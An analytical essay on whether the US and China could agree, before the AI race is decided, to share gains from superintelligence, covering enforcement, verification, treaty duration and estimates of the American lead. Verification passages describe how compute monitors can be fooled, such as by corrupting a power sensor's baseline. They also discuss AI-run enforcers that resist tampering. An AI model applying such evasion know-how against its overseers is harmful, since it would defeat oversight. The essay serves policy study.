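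Alternatively, the two powers could build an enforcer together, such as an impartial military run by AI systems bound to the terms of the deal. The risk with human enforcers has always been that whoever captures them wins everything. Forethought suggests that jointly designed AI could in principle be tamper-proof and easy to check. Both states would have to be able to inspect its design and confirm that it remained stronger than either of them. If they got the design wrong, they would give a third party the decisive advantage. This would also differ greatly from past practice. In the agreements that AMC Insights (2026) examined, states most often inspected one another instead of creating a new body.

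The fourth remedy is to develop the key technology jointly, so that there is no single winner. In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) want to prevent a leader from secretly keeping its best model and sharing an inferior one. They propose merging a top American AI company with a top Chinese one, for example OpenAI and DeepSeek, into a lab backed by both governments. The lab would train one base model and adapt it separately for each country. Each government would get roughly half the computing power for running the models, since a state would gain little from having the same model as its rival if the rival could run 10,000 times as many copies.

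The joint lab protects both countries only while it remains the best in the world. Each government would have to know that the other was not running a better project elsewhere, perhaps using ideas its researchers had brought home from the joint lab. The country with more chips would also have to give some up or leave them idle. The joint lab reduces the reward for secrecy but still needs much of the same verification.

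### What can inspectors check today?

Imperfect verification can be enough. In the example with equal shares, suppose a breakaway always succeeds if nobody detects it in time and always fails otherwise. A state that cares only about its average outcome would then keep the deal if the chance of timely detection was above 62.5 per cent.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) says inspectors must check both that a country uses its known data centres as it claims and that it has no hidden ones. It describes six approaches that could each eventually provide separate evidence: security features inside chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and espionage. Countries could use the last three fairly soon, though it is unclear how well they would work. Countries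 will probably be able to get around the first three until researchers make substantial progress.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 hardware mechanisms and finds that those a treaty would need most are the least mature. For example, chips that securely count their own calculations would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread. By then more countries may be able to make advanced chips, which would make it harder to impose a common design. Ansari thinks developers should aim for hardware that shows evidence of tampering, as in nuclear inspections, rather than hardware that nobody can tamper with. But nuclear inspections are easier in some ways, because nuclear material is radioactive and can't be copied like a computer file.

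| Method | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to data centres | Available now | Inspectors can't watch everything all the time |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Nearly ready | Staff may be loyal or lie |
| Sensors on a chip's power supply | Tested on a single chip | The operator can corrupt the baseline |
| Recorders on a data centre's outside connections | Designed but not built | Work whose results never leave the building |
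| Metering inside chips | Years away | Tampering and hidden flaws in the design |

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested one of the sensors by clamping a probe to the power supply of an Nvidia chip. He taught a monitor to recognise permitted work without showing it any forbidden training. The monitor then caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary use, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. But it was easy to sabotage. Adding 90 seconds of training to the roughly 28 minutes of recordings used to set the alarm threshold made the monitor miss one kind of hidden training completely, with no sign that anything was wrong. The test also used a very small model and did not include an operator who adapted to the monitor.

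*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different problem, that neither government would trust a recording device made by the other. The proposed design would take a digital fingerprint of everything entering or leaving a data centre, and let the operator check that the inspector received only the fingerprints. Inspectors could later demand the data behind any fingerprint. With 3,200 random checks, they would have a 96 per cent chance of catching an operator that misreported one record in a thousand. The device would not reveal a hidden data centre, and it is meant to keep the results of secret work from getting out, not to prevent the work itself.

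In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue that physical inspections can often substitute for technical tools that don't exist yet. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* concludes that states could verify rules on data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, but that detailed rules on mobile devices such as weapons would probably face severe political obstacles.

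The draft agreement by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues shows how much access this might require. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations, a limit several leading models had already exceeded by 2025, and monitor those above 10²². Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000, outside a monitored facility. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips. The agreement would also restrict research, because better algorithms could produce more powerful AI from the same number of calculations.

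Governments may refuse such access because inspectors can also spy. This trade-off is worst when a technology's military and civilian uses look alike and both are widespread. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would stand out from civilian AI. Goldstein and Salib expect the same frontier models to cure diseases, create wealth and win wars, which makes it seem more likely that such a project would look like civilian AI. The 1963 nuclear test ban is a discouraging precedent. War on the Rocks recounts that seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, and the two sides could not agree on inspections, so the treaty left out underground tests.

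Even perfect inspection would only reveal that a state was breaking away. The other state would still need the means and the will to stop it.

### Do people keep promises made behind a veil?

Klaser, Sacconi and Faillo (2021), in *John Rawls and compliance to climate change agreements*, tested this in a laboratory in Trento with 141 participants. Groups of three represented successive generations in a chain. Each group started with €21 in a common pot, and each member could take up to €7. If the group left at least €6, the experimenters refilled the pot for the next group. Otherwise the chain ended and the later groups got only their €3 attendance fee.

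In one version, each group first had to agree unanimously on a non-binding rule, without knowing its place in the chain. Eighteen of the 20 groups agreed to take no more than €5 each so that the chain could continue. Of the 24 people who then got a turn, 19 kept to their group's rule. Three of those 19 belonged to a group that had agreed to take more, so 16 of the 21 people who had promised restraint kept their word. The other five, each in a different group, ended their chains by taking €7. No chain got past the second group. People who had made no agreement behaved about the same, with roughly 70 per cent in both versions taking €5 or less.

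So the veil produced agreement but no visible improvement in behaviour. We can infer very little about states from this, because most participants were probably students, they stood to gain €2 by cheating, and they faced no inspections, retaliation or voters. They also made their promises to members of their own group, but breaking them hurt strangers further down the chain, whereas breaking a treaty hurts others who signed it.

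Klaser and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Wolf and Dron that is closer to a treaty in this respect. Five players agreed how to share a sum before learning the order in which they would take from it. Those who went first still took advantage of their position, and the sum was shared no more fairly than without an agreement. But in other experiments, people who had agreed how to divide money without knowing which position they would hold mostly complied if they expected the others to.

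### Is an unreliable promise worth having?

Stronger parties have sometimes broken their word once it suited them. In the 1868 Treaty of Fort Laramie, the United States reserved the Black Hills for the Sioux. An army expedition reported gold there in 1874, and Congress took the land three years later. Russia pledged to respect Ukraine's borders in 1994, as Ukraine gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory, but seized Crimea in 2014. Two notorious cases can't show how often this happens, and in both it was obvious from the start which side was stronger. But they show that a promise may not protect a state that has lost the means to defend itself.

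Forethought replies that both sides can accept some risk that a deal will collapse if it is attractive enough, especially if they can recover what they put in. Forethought is more hopeful than not that some mix of the remedies could work, but warns that leaders may find the most promising ones too strange and untested.

Whether this reply succeeds depends on what a state gives up by signing. In the example with 10,000 units, even odds and logarithmic utility, a broken deal leaves the winner with everything and the loser with 1 unit, just as the race would have. A state then loses nothing by signing, so even a small chance of the deal holding makes signing worthwhile.

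Now suppose that each state has weapons that would let it keep 1,000 units if it lost the race, but the deal requires both to give them up. If the deal held, each would get 5,000 units. If the winner broke it, the loser would again be left with 1. Each state should sign only if it thinks the deal has at least an 87 per cent chance of holding. A deal that let both keep their weapons until the winner had delivered would require much less trust. But it would raise the question of who had to give up its main advantage first, which divided the Americans and Soviets in 1946.

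## How long should an agreement made in ignorance bind?

A deal to share the gains from AI works as insurance only if it still binds after one side learns that it has won. But states that sign before they know who will win also don't know much else, such as what AI will be able to do, which resources will matter and what inspectors will be able to check. Some of their terms will probably turn out to be wrong, and the longer those terms last, the more harm they will do.

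David Collingridge described a general version of this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, a society can easily change it but can't foresee the harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, industries depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. He recalled a British royal commission in the 1900s that thought the worst thing about motor cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads. He recommended preferring decisions that are easy to correct. That is good advice for roads or power stations, but it would let the winner escape a sharing agreement more easily.

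### Why permanent terms are harder to agree

States that expect to deal with each other for a long time find it easier to keep an agreement. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, points out that the same expectation can make the agreement harder to reach, because better terms are worth more the longer they last.

In Fearon's model, two states can choose between two deals, and each prefers a different one. Both hold out, losing something every day without a deal, until one gives in. In one of his examples, a state gets 1 a year from the deal it prefers, 0 from the other and −5 from having no deal, so even the worse deal is much better than none. If both states discount the future by 10 per cent a year, the chance that they agree within a year can be as low as 63 per cent.

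Fearon adds that states settle faster when the gains from cooperating will last only for a limited time. Extending his example gives these chances of agreement within a year:

| How long the gains last | Governments discount by 10% a year | Governments discount by 2% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 94% | 90% |
| 25 years | 67% | 40% |
| For ever | 63% | 18% |

A treaty with an end date should have a similar effect. Five-year terms make agreement much easier in both columns. A 25-year term makes little difference to impatient governments, which care little about what happens after that. It helps patient governments more, and they are also the most likely to keep a deal.

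Fearon admits that real states can usually split the difference, and that bargaining theory doesn't settle whether long delays would then disappear. A state that holds out in a large group also risks the others going ahead without it, which isn't a risk when two great powers negotiate with each other. Fearon cites John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, who argued in 1955 that the Soviet economy could not keep up the arms race indefinitely, so the United States should not give up its bargaining power for little in return.

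Some statistical evidence supports the theory. Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff (2015), in *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?*, used a random sample of agreements and found that those without an end date took twice as long to negotiate as short-term ones. Part of the gap may come from subject matter, since states tend to want permanent agreements on issues that are hard to settle anyway, such as borders.

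Buchanan expected durable rules to be easier to agree on, because people can't tell how a rule will treat them decades later. The two arguments conflict less than they seem to, because Fearon's states know exactly which deal each of them prefers and Buchanan's citizens don't. Permanence should therefore be a small obstacle to agreement while neither side can tell which terms favour it, and a large one once they can.

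### What governments usually do

Most governments avoid permanent agreements. *The Continent of International Law* (Koremenos 2016) examined a random sample of treaties registered with the United Nations and found that the typical one has an end date. More than 80 per cent of economic agreements and just over half of environmental ones have end dates. According to Onderco, in *Networked Nonproliferation*, Koremenos's figures show that about half of security treaties have a limited term, averaging five years.

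*Contracting around International Uncertainty* (Koremenos 2005) treats a limited term as a kind of insurance. States use it more when they are more uncertain and more averse to risk, and less when it is burdensome. In an earlier model, from *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (Koremenos 2001), states don't know at first how an agreement will divide the gains, but they find out by living under it and then renegotiate. This works less well if so much else is changing that they can't tell which results came from the agreement, which would be a serious problem during rapid progress in AI. *Uncertainty, Context, and the Duration of International Agreements* argues that the legal and institutional setting of the negotiations also affects how long states want a treaty to last.

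*Rational Design* (Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, 2001) made three predictions about flexibility (how easily an agreement can adapt to new circumstances) and compared them with eight case studies.

| Prediction | Cases that tested it | Cases that supported it |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements are more flexible when the future is more uncertain | 5 | 5 |
| Agreements are more flexible when states disagree more about dividing the gains | 4 | 3 |
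| Agreements are less flexible when they have more members | 1 | 1 |

This is encouraging but not a severe test, because each contributor concentrated on the predictions most relevant to their own case. Two contributors, Ronald Mitchell and Patricia Keilbach, also found a reason for rigid terms. When each side benefits only if the other does exactly what it promised, both want specific, binding terms. A bargain in which the winner of a race pays the loser is one example.

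Exit clauses involve a similar trade-off. Helfer, in *Flexibility in International Agreements*, reports that 60 per cent of a random sample of 142 treaties let a state withdraw. Easy exit encourages more states to join and to accept deeper commitments, but it also tempts them to leave when complying becomes inconvenient. Their partners expect this and so invest less in the treaty.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty's 25 years

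The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted the Non-Proliferation Treaty to last indefinitely but, as Onderco recounts, several European governments objected. West Germany worried that its industry would fall behind in nuclear technology. Italy's delegate warned that future generations would burst out of an "iron corset". Italy proposed a renewable term that would let countries leave at the end of each period, but the Soviet Union rejected such an easy exit.

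The duration clause of the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was a compromise. Twenty-five years after the treaty took effect, a conference would decide by majority vote whether to continue it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. West Germany preferred five to ten years. One historian thinks the negotiators chose 25 because the nuclear age was barely that old.

Everyone knew which five states would keep their weapons. The other states were unsure how safe they would be without a bomb, how much civilian technology they would miss out on, and whether the nuclear powers would ever disarm. Koremenos argues that her model covers this kind of uncertainty and predicts the solution the parties chose.

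By 1995 the European objections had largely gone. The United States had given its allies military help and security guarantees, and many Europeans had come to see nuclear weapons as undesirable. Opposition now came mainly from the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries. Some critics wanted fixed or conditional extensions, to keep pressure on the nuclear powers to disarm. The conference met in New York from 17 April to 12 May and ended in a "package deal" (Selezneva, 2025, *Russian-American Cooperation on NPT Extension*). The parties made the treaty permanent and adopted a stronger review process, disarmament principles and a resolution on the Middle East.

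States had tried the treaty, found it acceptable and then made it permanent, which is how a limited term is supposed to work. But the time limit did not remove every doubt, since West Germany and Italy ratified only in 1975. The voting rule also mattered, because both options in the text extended the treaty and a majority could decide for everyone, so no single government could demand major concessions in return for its consent.

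By agreeing to extend the NPT indefinitely in 1995, the states without nuclear weapons gave up some bargaining power, because they could no longer threaten to let the treaty lapse. All five nuclear powers that the treaty recognises still have their weapons. *The NPT & the sources of nuclear restraint* (Potter, 2010) describes a series of "body blows" to the regime after the extension, but a fixed term would probably not have stopped North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003.

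### When short terms defeat the purpose

A limited term works best if the parties are about as strong at renewal as they were at signing, which may not be the case in a race to build superintelligence. Forethought warns that the stronger side at renewal would get terms that reflect its power, and that both sides might race before then to be the stronger one.

The earlier example with 10,000 units shows roughly how much the states could lose. Suppose two states with even odds agree to renegotiate everything on a fixed date. Each will then get the least it would accept plus half of any surplus. The value of this arrangement to them today depends on how much they will have learned by then.

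| Leader's chance of winning at renewal | Leader gets | Other state gets | Value to each state at signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 90% | 6,989 | 3,011 | 4,587 |
| 99% | 9,560 | 440 | 2,052 |
| 100% | 10,000 | 1 | 100 |

A short agreement keeps most of its value if it comes up for renewal while the race is still open, but loses all of it if the race is over by then. Nobody knows when the race will end, so setting a fixed renewal date is a gamble. Even a modest permanent guarantee of 1,000 units, worth 3,000 to each state, would be better than an equal split that the states would reopen once one of them was 99 per cent sure of winning.

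Renewal also gives each state a reason to race. Suppose the leader at renewal will have a 99 per cent chance of winning. A state that raises its chance of being that leader from 50 to 60 per cent increases the value of its position from about 2,050 units to 2,790. If both states try this, neither gains an advantage and the deal may collapse.

Negotiators would probably delay agreement. Simsek and Yildiz's *Durability, Deadline, and Election Effects in Bargaining* (2014) finds that negotiators who are optimistic about their future bargaining power tend to wait until just before a deadline to agree. Such a delay would be dangerous if the balance of power could change within months.

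Contract length can also affect who joins. In Battaglini and Harstad's *Participation and Duration of Environmental Agreements* (2012), countries cut pollution and invest in clean technology. As in Schmidt and Strausz's model, a country that can make cuts cheaply gets a heavier target at the next negotiation, so countries invest too little unless a long agreement protects them. In Battaglini and Harstad's model, only large coalitions commit for long, so a country that stays out may leave the others with a short agreement and too little investment. This prospect can persuade it to join.

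A deal between two powers has no large coalition to protect, but the problem with investment remains. For example, a state that expects new talks in five years has reason not to move its best researchers from capability to safety, because doing so would weaken its bargaining position.

### Agreements that could last for millions of years

Treaties have so far depended on people, who change their minds, die and lose elections. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that AI that can do everything a person can would make far more durable institutions possible.

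Such an institution could store a detailed account of its aims and copy it without errors. If its AI systems began to drift from those aims, it could consult a fresh copy of the AI with the original values. It could also have many copies judge a hard case separately and follow the majority. If most of the world's economic and military powers created the institution and gave it the means to defend itself, it might pursue its aims for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. Finnveden and colleagues claim that this is feasible, not that it is likely. Such an institution would also need a way to make AI reliably pursue the goals its designers intend, which nobody has yet found.

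This possibility makes a jointly built AI enforcer a much bigger commitment than an ordinary treaty. If the winner can't corrupt the enforcer, the parties may not be able to correct it either, unless they design it to allow corrections. Finnveden and colleagues point out that an institution could resist every influence except the decisions of particular people. The drafters of an AI treaty could therefore let the two powers change the terms together but not alone.

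### Wait or commit?

Toby Ord and William MacAskill both argue for delaying irreversible choices. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord proposes that humanity should first make itself safe from catastrophe, then spend a long period reflecting on what kind of future it wants. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill warns that locking in today's values would also lock in today's moral mistakes.

Forethought replies that some deals depend on shared ignorance, so the parties must make them "early, or never". If the great powers wait, one of them may win outright and impose its values on everyone else, which is the kind of permanent mistake that Ord and MacAskill want to avoid. MacAskill accepts that people may need to lock in some institutions to prevent anyone from locking in a single set of values.

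The harder objection is that states might sign before they are wise enough to judge what they are giving up. Forethought distinguishes this from the regret of a party that bought insurance and turned out not to need it. Its example of bad judgement is Russia in the 1990s, where the government gave citizens vouchers for shares of the national wealth. Most people sold theirs almost immediately for very little, because they were struggling with high inflation and knew little about stock markets.

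Forethought suggests several safeguards, some meant mainly for deals between individuals. A cap could stop anyone from staking more than, say, 10 per cent of their eventual claim on future resources. A future AI model could also be allowed to cancel a deal if it judged that a party had seriously misunderstood the terms, given what was knowable at the time. For great powers, Forethought suggests a first deal covering only the resources likely to be useful within about 20 years, with a promise to negotiate the rest later.

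The cap would work well for states. If the winner had to hand over only a tenth of its resources, the loser would still get the 1,000 units that provide most of the insurance, and a badly designed deal would do limited damage. Voiding rules look much riskier. The winner would have a strong incentive to claim it had signed by mistake, and it might also control the AI that judged the claim. Staged terms would keep states from committing resources they don't yet understand, but the later stages would offer little protection if one side had already pulled ahead.

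### What to fix and what to leave open

States should settle a term early if waiting would mainly show them who gains from it, and leave it open if waiting would mainly show them how to write it better. For an AI agreement, that suggests roughly the following.

| Term | When to settle it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The smallest share any party can receive | Now, permanently | The winner would have little reason to offer it later, and a percentage works whatever the total |
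| A ban on conquering or disabling another party | Now, permanently | The victim might never recover from a breach |
| Who can change the agreement, and how | Now, permanently | A winner would write these rules for itself |
| Computing limits and inspection methods | Now, with frequent updates | Technology will soon make the details obsolete |
| How to divide everything above the minimum | Later | Nobody knows yet which resources will matter |
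| How each party uses its share | Leave to each party | They can share resources without sharing values |

Permanent terms should use formulas instead of naming countries, since the lists of countries in the 1992 climate convention have proved hard to change. The default when a review fails also matters. The Antarctic mining ban continues unless its members agree to change it, while a single objection can stop the Arctic fishing agreement from renewing. An AI agreement would need a rule closer to the Antarctic one, because the winner would be the party most likely to object to renewal.

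Helfer describes two kinds of exit rule that could help. Investment treaties often protect existing investments for 10 to 20 years after the treaty ends. Under some conventions on the laws of war, a state's withdrawal takes effect only after any war it is fighting has ended. An AI agreement could likewise keep the minimum share in force after a party left, and delay any withdrawal announced during a race.

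Even this short list could contain serious mistakes. A ban on conquest, for example, might not cover a state that used AI to gain control through persuasion or trade. The parties should therefore be able to change permanent terms, but only with the consent of those the terms protect. A weak state might still consent under pressure, or sell its rights for too little, as many Russians did with their vouchers. Requiring it to confirm its consent several years later would give it time to reconsider.

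## How much uncertainty about the AI leader is left, and what is being negotiated?

A government has a selfish reason to guarantee its rival a minimum share only while it might lose. At the end of 2026, the United States and China are the only countries with a serious chance of leading in AI. The United States is ahead, but its lead looks small or enormous depending on the measure.

### Fourteen times the chips, three months ahead

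The American advantage is largest in computing power. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate that Huawei is running the equivalent of about 81,000 Nvidia H100s at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, with a 90 per cent range of 36,000 to 141,000. Horinger is probably one of China's largest AI data centres, but the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times its capacity. The paper's figures imply that all the Ascend 910C chips Huawei had sold by March 2026 would together provide only about 60 per cent of Colossus 2's capacity.

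Comparing whole companies gives a similar picture. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce roughly 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia and is unlikely to catch up by 2030. The gap between the two countries is much smaller in electrical capacity. According to *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026), American data centres will have 56 gigawatts by the end of 2026 and Chinese ones over 24. Electrical capacity is a poor measure of AI computing power, because many data centres do ordinary computing and American chips do more computing per watt. But power could matter more if it becomes the bottleneck, and *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) argues that China's electricity boom could help it narrow the gap.

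China also rents computing power abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) reports that this gives it the equivalent of 1 million H100s this year, and could give it 2.8 million by the end of 2027. American policy can change these numbers quickly, so part of the uncertainty about who will lead comes from not knowing what the United States, the present leader, will allow. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that selling China three million Nvidia H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce for itself until at least 2028. In November, however, Washington and the American AI companies moved against smuggled chips, rented chips and the use of American models' answers to train Chinese ones, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

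The lead looks much smaller in comparisons of the models themselves. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long models that anyone can download took to match the scores of closed ones. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. Epoch AI, the research group that Cottier and Bye write for, estimates that the best downloadable models have lagged by an average of four months since January.

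These figures may understate China's lag. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public tests, but eight to ten months on tests whose questions are not public. Developers can tune their models to public tests, deliberately or not. The comparison also covers only released models. It isn't strictly between countries, since Raschka's list includes Amazon's Ergo, which was 177 days behind.

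The gap also changes quickly. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot's model scored 55 in October on an index compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, behind only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 58. A diplomat who checked those scores would have thought the race nearly level. Six weeks later, Moonshot's model trailed the top closed models by 11 or 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

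A small lead could also grow if AI speeds up AI research. METR, a nonprofit evaluator that had access to Anthropic's internal data, estimates in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. But METR would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other developers' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current speed-up to AI.

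### From a lead to the odds of winning

These measures suggest different odds because they describe different parts of the race. Test scores show what each side has built. Computing power affects what each can build next and how many copies it can run. The pace of research determines whether today's lead will last.

Suppose Chinese developers are three months behind. If American developers double their pace for a year and the Chinese don't, the gap will grow to 15 months of progress at the old pace. If the Americans speed up by a factor of only 1.4, it will grow to about eight months. But if both double their pace, the gap will remain three months of progress at the old pace, which the Chinese could then cover in six weeks. METR studied one American company, so we can't tell from its work which of these is happening.

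The odds also depend on how predictable progress is. In the table below, the expected lead is how much sooner the leader should finish. Luck can shift that lead in either direction, and these shifts are assumed to follow a normal distribution.

| Expected lead | Leader's chance of winning if the standard deviation is a year | If it is three months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 60% | 84% |
| 9 months | 77% | Over 99% |
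| 2 years | 98% | Over 99% |

The United States seems to be a clear favourite to win the AI race, but the evidence doesn't justify near certainty. Someone who trusts the test scores and expects surprises could put its chance at 60 per cent, while someone who thinks computing power will decide the race could put it at 98. In Forethought's model of a deal between great powers, there is still a large surplus to share when the favourite's chance of winning is 80 or 90 per cent.

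Disagreement over who is likely to win may be a bigger obstacle to a deal than the actual odds. Washington can point to chips and Beijing to models and electricity, so each has a respectable measure that favours its own side. If each becomes confident of winning, no division will satisfy both.

Some of the best evidence is also private. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it "could accelerate other AI developers". This is a reasonable commercial precaution, but people in the United States may therefore know much more about the American lead than anyone in Beijing does. If the US government suddenly favored an equal split, China would have reason to wonder whether American research had stalled.

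### What can other countries bargain with?

Most governments, including those of Kenya and Portugal, know they will not build superintelligence first, so they can't offer to share their winnings in return for a similar promise. They would gain from a general sharing agreement, but the likely winners can insure themselves against losing without including them.

Some countries can also offer or withhold AI chips or what is needed to make them. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, a Dutch company makes the machines needed for the most advanced ones, and South Korean companies make much of the memory. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could each slow both the United States and China, but all three rely on the United States for their security, which makes it hard to use this leverage against Washington. Their leverage over China may also weaken. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage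 over Huawei in usable high-bandwidth memory, a component that AI chips need, to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028 as Chinese production grows.

Countries that host data centres have a different kind of power, because they can cut off foreign customers or demand computing time in exchange for land and electricity. They could also help enforce a treaty. Scher and colleagues suggest that the great powers could move important AI infrastructure to third countries, which could confiscate or destroy it if its owner abandoned the agreement.

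The United States and China need other countries' consent more for an agreement to halt AI development than for one to share the gains. They could divide their gains without asking anyone, but if they halted development together, Scher and colleagues think the next closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. Other countries could therefore ask for something in return for halting too, as poorer countries did when they won orbital slots. The United States and China could respond with sanctions instead of concessions, so this bargaining works best for countries that would be hard to coerce.

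### Companies are less sure than countries

It is less certain which company will lead than which country will. In the October scores, the best models from Anthropic, Moonshot, OpenAI and Google were within five points of one another. The US government may be fairly sure that an American company will lead without knowing which, so each company has more reason than its government to insure against losing. An exchange of promises like the Windfall Clause would suit the companies well, although competition law could make it hard for rivals to agree on anything that also slowed them down. Chip makers need insurance less because they can sell to whichever company wins.

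Companies can't sign treaties, but they can lobby for or against them. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the industry to slow down. The company's redactions suggest that it is also careful to protect its lead. A company can want everyone to slow down and still not want to fall behind if others don't, so companies' calls for restraint seem to be weak evidence that any of them would accept it alone.

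A company's lead belongs to its country only if the government can control how the company uses it. If a winning company could defy its government, a promise between states would bind the government but not the company.

### What is on the table?

Direct contact between the United States and China has dealt more with the dangers of AI than with its gains. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Both countries would suffer from an accidental nuclear war whoever led in AI, so this commitment doesn't depend on the leader being unknown. It was also easy to make, because it included no inspections and neither government had announced that it wanted AI to control those decisions.

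The United Nations has mainly set up a process for studying and discussing AI. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a regular dialogue between governments, which is to meet in Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Both deal only with non-military uses, which leaves out the possibility that one state could use AI to dominate the rest. The United States has little enthusiasm for going further. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that his government rejected centralised control of AI by international bodies. China proposed a world AI cooperation organisation in July 2025, partly to help developing countries gain access to the technology.

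Proposals at the UN to share AI's benefits are small beside the sums in Forethought's examples. In February 2026 the secretary-general, António Guterres, asked for $3 billion for a fund to help developing countries build AI capacity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the Horinger data centre cost $6.4 billion, so the fund would pay for less than half of it. Such a fund divides gains, but everyone can already see who would give and who would receive, so donors might contribute out of generosity or to win influence, but not as insurance.

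The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, published in November 2025, is far more ambitious. It would halt progress towards superintelligence until developers could make it safe, which might take decades. The United States and China would be the only initial members of its Executive Council, and each could veto the council's decisions. The agreement would have no end date, but the council would hold a review conference every three years. A country could leave on 12 months' notice, provided it first gave up or disabled its large clusters of AI chips. If it then tried to build superintelligence, the remaining members could attack the facilities.

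The veto is a serious weakness. Inspectors could visit a suspected secret site only if the council agreed unanimously, so the United States and China could each block inspections on their own territory. Both could still rely on their own intelligence agencies and on inspectors at declared sites. But a government that had hidden a data centre would have the strongest reason to use its veto, and its rival would then have to choose between sanctions, force and leaving the agreement.

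Scher and colleagues aim to prevent a catastrophe rather than divide the gains from AI, but their draft would still affect who gains. It offers member countries security and access to permitted AI infrastructure. They acknowledge that the United States would give up its lead at the frontier. But owners could keep their chips and keep running existing AI on them, so the country with the most chips would retain much of its advantage in everyday uses, which China might object to.

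Only a government that thought it could control superintelligence would care about its odds of winning, because it would see the halt as giving up a race it might win. Scher and colleagues say neither country is worried enough yet. They suggest starting with hotlines and a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids and hospitals, then adding advance notice of large training runs.

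| Proposal | Main purpose | Does it depend on unknown winners? |
|---|---|---|
| US–China statement on nuclear weapons | Limit a shared danger | No |
| UN panel and dialogue | Set up a process | No |
| UN fund for AI capacity | Divide gains, on a small scale | No, the donors are obvious |
| Halt to superintelligence (Scher and colleagues) | Limit a shared danger | Only if a government thinks it could win safely |
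| Sharing between great powers (Forethought) | Divide gains | Yes |

The talks on autonomous weapons also aim to limit a danger. Only Forethought's proposal clearly needs the veil of uncertainty, and it comes from researchers, not governments.

### Is the chance closing?

Agreements to limit AI may have a deadline that doesn't depend on who is winning. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of calculations needed to train an AI to a given level falls by a factor of three each year. After three years of that trend, their draft's limit of 16 H100s outside monitored sites would have to fall below a single chip to be equally strict. Governments may also build secret data centres in the meantime, which inspectors would have to find.

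The deadline for sharing agreements depends on how fast the odds become clear. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration at Anthropic from continuing over the next year. If American companies pull far ahead, a deal that looks attractive to Washington today might not a year from now. Governments may not get a clear warning. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

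There is a good case against acting on any of this. Published estimates of China's data-centre capacity differ by a factor of 15, according to Everlyn and colleagues, and METR's estimates of the speed-up at Anthropic range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analyses the tests. Even a perfect measurement of the lead wouldn't show whether three months, or three years, would be enough for one nuclear-armed state to dominate another. If it wouldn't be, the two governments could end up accepting intrusive inspections and permanent obligations to prevent a domination that was never going to happen.

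This is a strong objection to expensive terms, but a weaker one to a promise that takes effect only if somebody gains a decisive lead. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the race will end with one state holding 10,000 units and the other 1, with each equally likely to win, and that otherwise each will have 5,000. With logarithmic utility, each state would accept a guaranteed amount of about 3,380 units instead of taking the risk, which leaves a joint surplus of about 3,240. With square-root utility, the surplus is only about 560, and the cost of inspections could easily use that up.
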